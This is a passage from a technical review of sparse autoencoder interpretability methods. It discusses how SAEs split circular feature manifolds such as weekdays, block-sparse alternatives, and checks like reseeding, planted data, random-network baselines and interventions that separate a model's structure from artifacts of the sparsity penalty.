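| 24 | 1.006 |

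The L1 norm keeps falling towards 1, the smallest value that can reconstruct a vector of length one. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this effect in ReLU SAEs trained on a circle. The total loss fell slightly as they added latents and levelled off only after they had added dozens.

One concern is that a large SAE might spend its latents on a few common manifolds instead of learning rarer concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts because it used so many latents on a single manifold, whose loss fell slowly as latents were added. But when the points on the manifold also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, trained SAEs didn't divide the manifold among many latents in this way.

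A likely reason is that a ReLU latent's arc depends on the input's length. If a latent is active within 30° of its direction for inputs of length 1, its threshold is 0.87. It is then active within 64° at length 2 and never active at length 0.5, so a set of narrow latents that suits one length fails at others. TopK's wedges don't change with length, so this protection may not extend to TopK. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether the problem occurs in real models.

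Bhalla and colleagues studied how SAEs represent continuous concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 19, activations for days formed a circle and those for years a helix, while temperatures and ages formed open lines. The shapes also affected the model's output. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly.

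An SAE could represent such a shape in three ways:

- *Capture.* A few latents that span the manifold are active everywhere on it, and their strengths give the position.
- *Shattering.* Each latent is active on its own stretch.
- *Dilution.* Many latents overlap, and no small group is enough.

The researchers trained five kinds of SAE, including L1, JumpReLU and TopK. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold the group could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which means dilution occurred. On the manifold for years, some latents followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others followed the decade. On the manifold for days, the latents divided the space with flat boundaries in the L1 SAE and into wedges in the TopK SAE,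 as Hindupur and colleagues' account predicts.

### Misreading the latents

The most obvious mistake in interpreting these latents one by one is to count a single continuous variable as many separate concepts. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in InceptionV1, an older image network known for neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. A single group of 16 dimensions covers all the orientations continuously, but SAE latents that filled in orientations those neurons missed had looked like additional detectors.

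Fel and colleagues call the large number of SAE latents an artifact of the method. This is convincing for the latents but less so for the neurons, because they are part of the network and each one also covers a narrow range of orientations.

A list of latents also leaves out which values are neighbours. You can't tell from seven correctly labelled weekday latents that Monday is next to Tuesday, or that the model can do arithmetic by moving around the circle. Comparing the dictionary vectors may not help either, since Bhalla and colleagues found that the cosines between them didn't show which latents belonged to the same manifold.

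Steering with one of these latents can fail for the same reason. On a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart. Adding one unit of the Thursday direction to a Monday activation produces a vector of length 0.44 that points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Adding three units brings the vector within 12° of Thursday but makes it more than twice the normal length. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use the Thursday latent, when the steering failed because it moved the activation in a straight line rather than around the circle.

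The shape of the regions can even make concepts look hierarchical when they aren't. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on overlapping clusters in a plane, none of which was a subtype of another. For each cluster, they found the latents that were active on all of its training examples, then took the region where all those latents were active. On average, an inner cluster's region contained 92–95% of its outer neighbour, while an outer cluster's region contained 70–73% of its inner neighbour. A half-plane that includes an inner cluster tends to include whatever lies farther out as well. Someone who saw only which latents were active could easily mistake the outer concept for a special case of the inner one.

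Grouping the latents before interpreting them can prevent some of these errors. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents are active together and which exclude each other. The model accounts for how often each latent is active. Without labels, it recovered groups for temperature and colour, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider this a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

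### Sparsity over blocks

A more direct solution is to change the penalty. Fel and colleagues divide the code into blocks of a few latents each and apply sparsity to whole blocks. One of their three versions uses the *group lasso* penalty,

λ(‖z₁‖₂ + ‖z₂‖₂ + …),

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the blocks. This is an L2 norm within each block and an L1 norm across them. It assumes that few concepts are present, but makes no assumption about which direction a concept takes inside its block. For the circle, a single block with two perpendicular dictionary vectors has a norm of exactly 1 at every point. The separate latents in the table above only approach that value as their number grows, so the incentive to divide the circle disappears.

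On artificial data made by summing lines and curved manifolds, the three block versions recovered between 93% and 97% of each concept's variance with one block, while a TopK SAE's best match recovered about 53%. These data had the structure that blocks assume, so the evidence from DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, is more informative. On DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when Fel and colleagues set the limit at 16.

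A fixed block size assumes, as TopK does, that all concepts have the same dimension, but an average of three is compatible with some concepts having one dimension and others ten. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested three-dimensional blocks on 64 straight and 64 curved concepts. The blocks recovered 77% of the concepts' variance, compared with 36% for an SAE of equal size. But some curved concepts split across two blocks, and up to three straight ones shared a block. The researchers then gave the dictionary a mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks. This mixture would have reached a lower loss than blocks of equal size if the blocks had been assigned correctly, but training did not find that assignment with any of the four selection rules they tried.

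## Tests that separate the model's structure from the penalty's effect

To check a surprising result from an SAE or probe, a researcher can refit with another penalty, retrain from other random starting points, plant a known answer, run the method on an untrained network, or intervene on the model. These checks catch different errors, and people often conclude more from a passed check than it supports.

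### Refitting under another penalty

The most direct check is to change the penalty and keep everything else the same. If the conclusion changes, the penalty was partly responsible for the original one. In the Gemma comparison, for example, switching to BatchTopK removed most of the apparently chat-only latents. Refitting doesn't show which answer is right, so Minder and colleagues needed a separate measurement, latent scaling, to settle that.

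If the conclusion holds under both penalties, the evidence for it is stronger when the penalties have less in common. TopK and BatchTopK both fix the number of active latents, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the number is right. Agreement between an L1 probe and an L2 probe is stronger evidence for a shared conclusion. For claims about neurons, refitting an L1 probe on rotated activations is another way to check for the penalty's effect. A very different constraint can also reveal more concepts. Hindupur and colleagues found that SpaDE detected clusters that the standard designs had missed.

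### Retraining from other random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. The activations came from a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, and each SAE had 32,768 latents. Latents have no fixed order, so an algorithm paired them one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using dictionary vectors. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

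By this rule the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical Pythia run appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

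They also learned that Google used a single seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. Latents may therefore match across two of those SAEs partly because the SAEs started from the same weights.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, which urges researchers to report agreement between runs. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average cosine of 0.80 between paired dictionary vectors. But they had chosen the settings that gave the highest agreement, and an average cosine is a more forgiving measure than a count of shared latents. The average was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the rarest.

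In the largest study of random seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then repeated the measurement for other designs.

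| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 SAE was the most reproducible and the least accurate. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more stable than TopK. Song and colleagues found TopK more stable, but their L1 SAEs had many rarely active latents that matched poorly and lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues gave inactive latents an extra training signal, which may explain part of the difference.

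Longer training helped only up to a point: the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### When disagreement is harmless

Two SAE runs can learn different latents and still both capture the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 concepts, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 with directions that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of vectors can cover a plane and each run found a different one.

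Something similar may happen in GPT-2, where one run's unstable latents lay largely in the subspace that another run's unstable latents occupied. But the effective dimension of that subspace is about 60% of the whole space, so a good deal of overlap would occur by chance.

Spare latents also cause disagreement between runs. Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 known concepts. The learned vectors matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but matched those from another run with only 0.77. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since the first figure uses only the best 80 latents and the second pairs all 160.

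Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs give different mechanisms for the same model, the mechanisms can't both be correct. That holds for claims about individual latents, but not for a claim about the plane, which both SAEs may have recovered.

### A strong prior makes runs agree

When Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 weight penalty to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the shared fraction of living latents rose from under 2% to about 35%. This overstates the gain in stability, because only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents survived. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600.

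The penalty also affects which latents remain. A rarely active latent gets little gradient from the data, so the penalty can shrink its weights to zero. Rare latents also recur least often across seeds, so removing them raises the fraction of latents shared between seeds, even if the penalty leaves the remaining latents unchanged.

Steering also improved with the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 living latents from each SAE, asked a language model to explain each one, and steered with the explained latents on three prompts. A second model judged whether the text had moved towards the explanation. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty (57 of 900 attempts) and 13.0% with it (72 of 555). There were fewer attempts with the penalty because 115 of the 300 penalized latents had no valid explanation. The improvement would have been smaller if steering with those latents had always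 failed, with a success rate of 8.0% (72 of 900), but that assumption is pessimistic because nobody steered with them.

The missing comparison is an unpenalized SAE with about 1,700 latents, which Jedryszek and Crook name as a next step. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow, so a smaller dictionary should agree more even without a weight penalty. Jedryszek and Crook also found that the penalty hardly changed how perpendicular the live dictionary vectors were at the sparsity they used for steering, and they attribute the better steering to the pruning. The penalty may still be a convenient way to find a good dictionary size.

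The same problem arises in the earlier example of a probe trained only on the activation (1, 1). With an L1 penalty, (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie, so different seeds can give different answers. Adding a small squared L2 penalty makes every run return (0.5, 0.5), even if the model uses only the first neuron. A strong enough prior makes runs agree whether or not it is true. Retraining from new seeds therefore measures how tightly the data and the penalty together determine the answer, but can't separate their contributions.

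This matters for the proposal to tune SAEs by their agreement. Song and colleagues found on artificial data that agreement drops when the number of active latents is too high or too low, so agreement could help in choosing that number. On GPT-2, however, agreement was higher at 32 active latents than at 64 or 80. Choosing by agreement would therefore lead to the smallest number tested, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments suggest that having too few active latents produces latents that mix concepts.

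### When agreement should mean more

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which only one sparse answer exists. David Donoho and Michael Elad published a central result in 2003. Suppose two codes z and z′ each have at most k active latents and rebuild the same activation:

Dz = Dz′, so D(z − z′) = 0.

The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so if the codes differ, some set of at most 2k dictionary vectors is linearly dependent. The *spark* of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set, so if the spark exceeds 2k, the two codes must be the same. For example, the four vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a spark of 3, so only codes with a single active latent are guaranteed to be unique. This is why the activation (2, 1) had several codes with two active latents.

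Computing the spark of a large dictionary is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes, so no efficient general method is known. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad's review *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* covers conditions that are easier to check. One uses μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two dictionary vectors, and guarantees a unique code if

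k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

This is too strict for most SAEs. With 4,096 vectors in 768 dimensions, μ can't be lower than about 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active latents. Nelson and colleagues used 40 in SAEs of that size. (The bound is a worst case, and many codes beyond it may still be unique.)

These results take the dictionary as given. For learned dictionaries, Song and colleagues adapt a theorem showing that two runs must learn the same vectors, up to order and scale, if both reconstruct the data exactly, their dictionaries have a large enough spark, and the data include a particular set of sparse combinations. With K latents, k of them active, that set has k·C(K, k)² members, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from K. This is 940,800 for 16 latents with 3 active, and more than 10¹⁹⁴ for 4,096 latents with 40 active. The data requirement is sufficient but far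 from necessary, since their TopK SAEs matched the true vectors with an average cosine of 0.97 in the 16-latent case after training on only 50,000 examples.

Other theorems assume different conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE recovers the true concepts, and that the solution is unique, when concepts are so rare that almost no activation contains more than one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of concepts is unknown, but requires each activation to contain few concepts and the concept directions to be nearly perpendicular.

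All of them assume that activations are sparse sums of directions. Accurate reconstruction partly tests this assumption, but agreement between runs doesn't. With k active latents out of K, an SAE without offsets can produce only reconstructions that lie on a finite collection of k-dimensional flat pieces of activation space. Activations spread through all d dimensions would almost never fall on one. So rebuilding *new* activations almost exactly from a few latents is evidence of sparse structure, and it makes agreement between runs much more meaningful. Current SAEs aren't that accurate. The TopK SAE in the table, with 64 active latents, leaves 11% of the variance unexplained.

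Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily increase agreement. Nelson and colleagues reduced reconstruction error on Pythia-160M with a more flexible encoder, but agreement fell slightly. Allowing negative strengths raised the error but increased the overlap in active latents from 40% to 63%.

### Planted answers

Researchers can measure a method's error directly only when they have planted the concepts in the data themselves, and the result depends on what they planted. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of 3,200 artificial concepts when all were equally common and 43% when their frequencies varied as widely as in real SAEs. Three other designs recovered 7–9% in the second case, while explaining about 71% of the variance. Failure on such data is strong evidence against a method, especially when the data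 satisfy its assumptions. A method that succeeds may still fail on real activations if they differ from the artificial ones.

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its scores can't be evidence of learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies. A language model wrote an explanation for each sampled latent, then used the explanation to predict where the latent was active.

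In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, and scores fell to about chance.

A likely reason is that text is already sparse before a network processes it. Suppose the inputs are sparse sums x = Dz. A random layer W turns them into

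Wx = (WD)z,

which has the same sparse code z and a different dictionary. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve this structure and may even strengthen it, but they leave open which effect matters more.

Another measurement did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. Latents in the random networks tended to be active on one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks covered more varied tokens in later layers. The experiment therefore shows that a good average explanation score is poor evidence of learned computation. It doesn't show that SAEs find nothing learned in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it does.

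Gerasimov and colleagues combined this control with the seed test. On a GPT-2 with random weights, explanation scores could still be high, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. This is the best evidence that agreement between runs can reflect the model's structure. If the TopK constraint alone had produced the agreement, it should have done so on the random network too. The same control would be useful for the L1 SAE with 81% stable latents and for the L2 weight penalty, since the penalty could be causing the stability in both cases.

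Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the model. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they trained some SAEs with either the dictionary vectors or the encoder weights frozen at their random starting values. In others, the dictionary vectors could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. These baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72).

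The soft version is less random than it sounds, because its vectors still have plenty of room to learn. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and the SAE had 73,728 latents. If the starting vectors are evenly distributed, the closest one to any given concept has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, and moving that vector as far as the rule allows raises the cosine to about 0.67. The fully frozen versions are the stricter test because their vectors can't move at all.

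### Intervening on the model

To show that a model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activation and see what happens to the output. Refitting and retraining can't show this. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from their SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing a set of stable latents hurt next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The four-to-one ratio more than offsets the fact that stable latents are active about 2.4 times as often, but it doesn't fully offset their tendency to have larger values.

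An effect on the output doesn't identify the direction that caused it, because many vectors can have nearly the same effect. Targeted edits, for example, change one fact about an entity and should leave its other facts alone. In Korznikov and colleagues' test of these edits, the partly random baselines scored 0.73 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. An intervention is therefore convincing only when compared with the same intervention using a random or frozen dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible latents.

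### Whether training can make an assumption true

The tests so far keep the model fixed and vary only the method. Developers also choose penalties when they train the model, and that training could give the model the structure that an SAE assumes.

*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, an ICML 2026 workshop study, trained 64 small vision transformers on traffic signs with different settings and then fitted SAEs to them. The models' weight decay was the main factor in how the SAEs behaved. A matched comparison found a sharp threshold near 0.01, below which the SAEs kept reusing the same small set of latents and above which they used a diverse set.

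Weight decay can change a model's structure by lowering the rank of its weight matrices, as well as shrinking individual weights. Suppose one layer multiplies a signal by a and the next by b, and the task requires ab = m. The squared penalty a² + b² is smallest when both have size √|m|, where it equals 2|m|, so a squared L2 penalty on the separate weights acts as an L1 penalty on their product. For two weight matrices with no non-linear function between them, the same argument gives an L1 penalty on the singular values of the product, which pushes some of them to zero and so lowers its rank. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) reports a bias towards low rank in several kinds of trained network, including a small vision transformer.

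Low rank means that a layer uses fewer dimensions, not that few concepts are active at once, so low rank alone doesn't explain the threshold. Another possible explanation is that weight decay changes the scale of activations, which changes the effective strength of the sparsity penalty unless the SAE rescales its inputs. Measuring the geometry without an SAE would help distinguish these explanations.

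Gohil, Sheng and Feng, in *ViSAEBench*, compared 60 SAEs on five vision transformers and found that most of the variation in scores came from which transformer was studied. Training a model to have a desired property can also fail. Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza, in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, added a loss that favours spatial locality. This concentrated the model's circuits but did not make individual neurons more specific to one concept.

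A sparse prior can therefore suit one model but not another with the same architecture, so a check on the first model doesn't show that the prior suits the second.

### An error that every check can miss

A researcher could run all of these checks, miss the circle of weekdays, and confidently report seven separate concepts. Text mentions only seven days, so the activations form seven clusters. SAEs trained from different seeds, with either L1 or TopK, could all learn the same seven latents. An untrained network would have no such circle, and removing the Monday latent would change the trained model's output about Mondays.

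The checks miss the error because every method describes an activation as a sum of directions. Nelson and colleagues describe an SAE as covering a curved surface with flat patches, and their theorem gives conditions under which each patch is nearly the same in every run. The patches can therefore be reproducible even when the surface is a single object. Tests on planted data also miss the error if researchers build the data only from directions. To find the circle, a researcher has to include a method that could represent one, such as an SAE with blocks of latents, or move the activation along the arc from Wednesday to Thursday and compare the model's output with its output after a straight-line edit.
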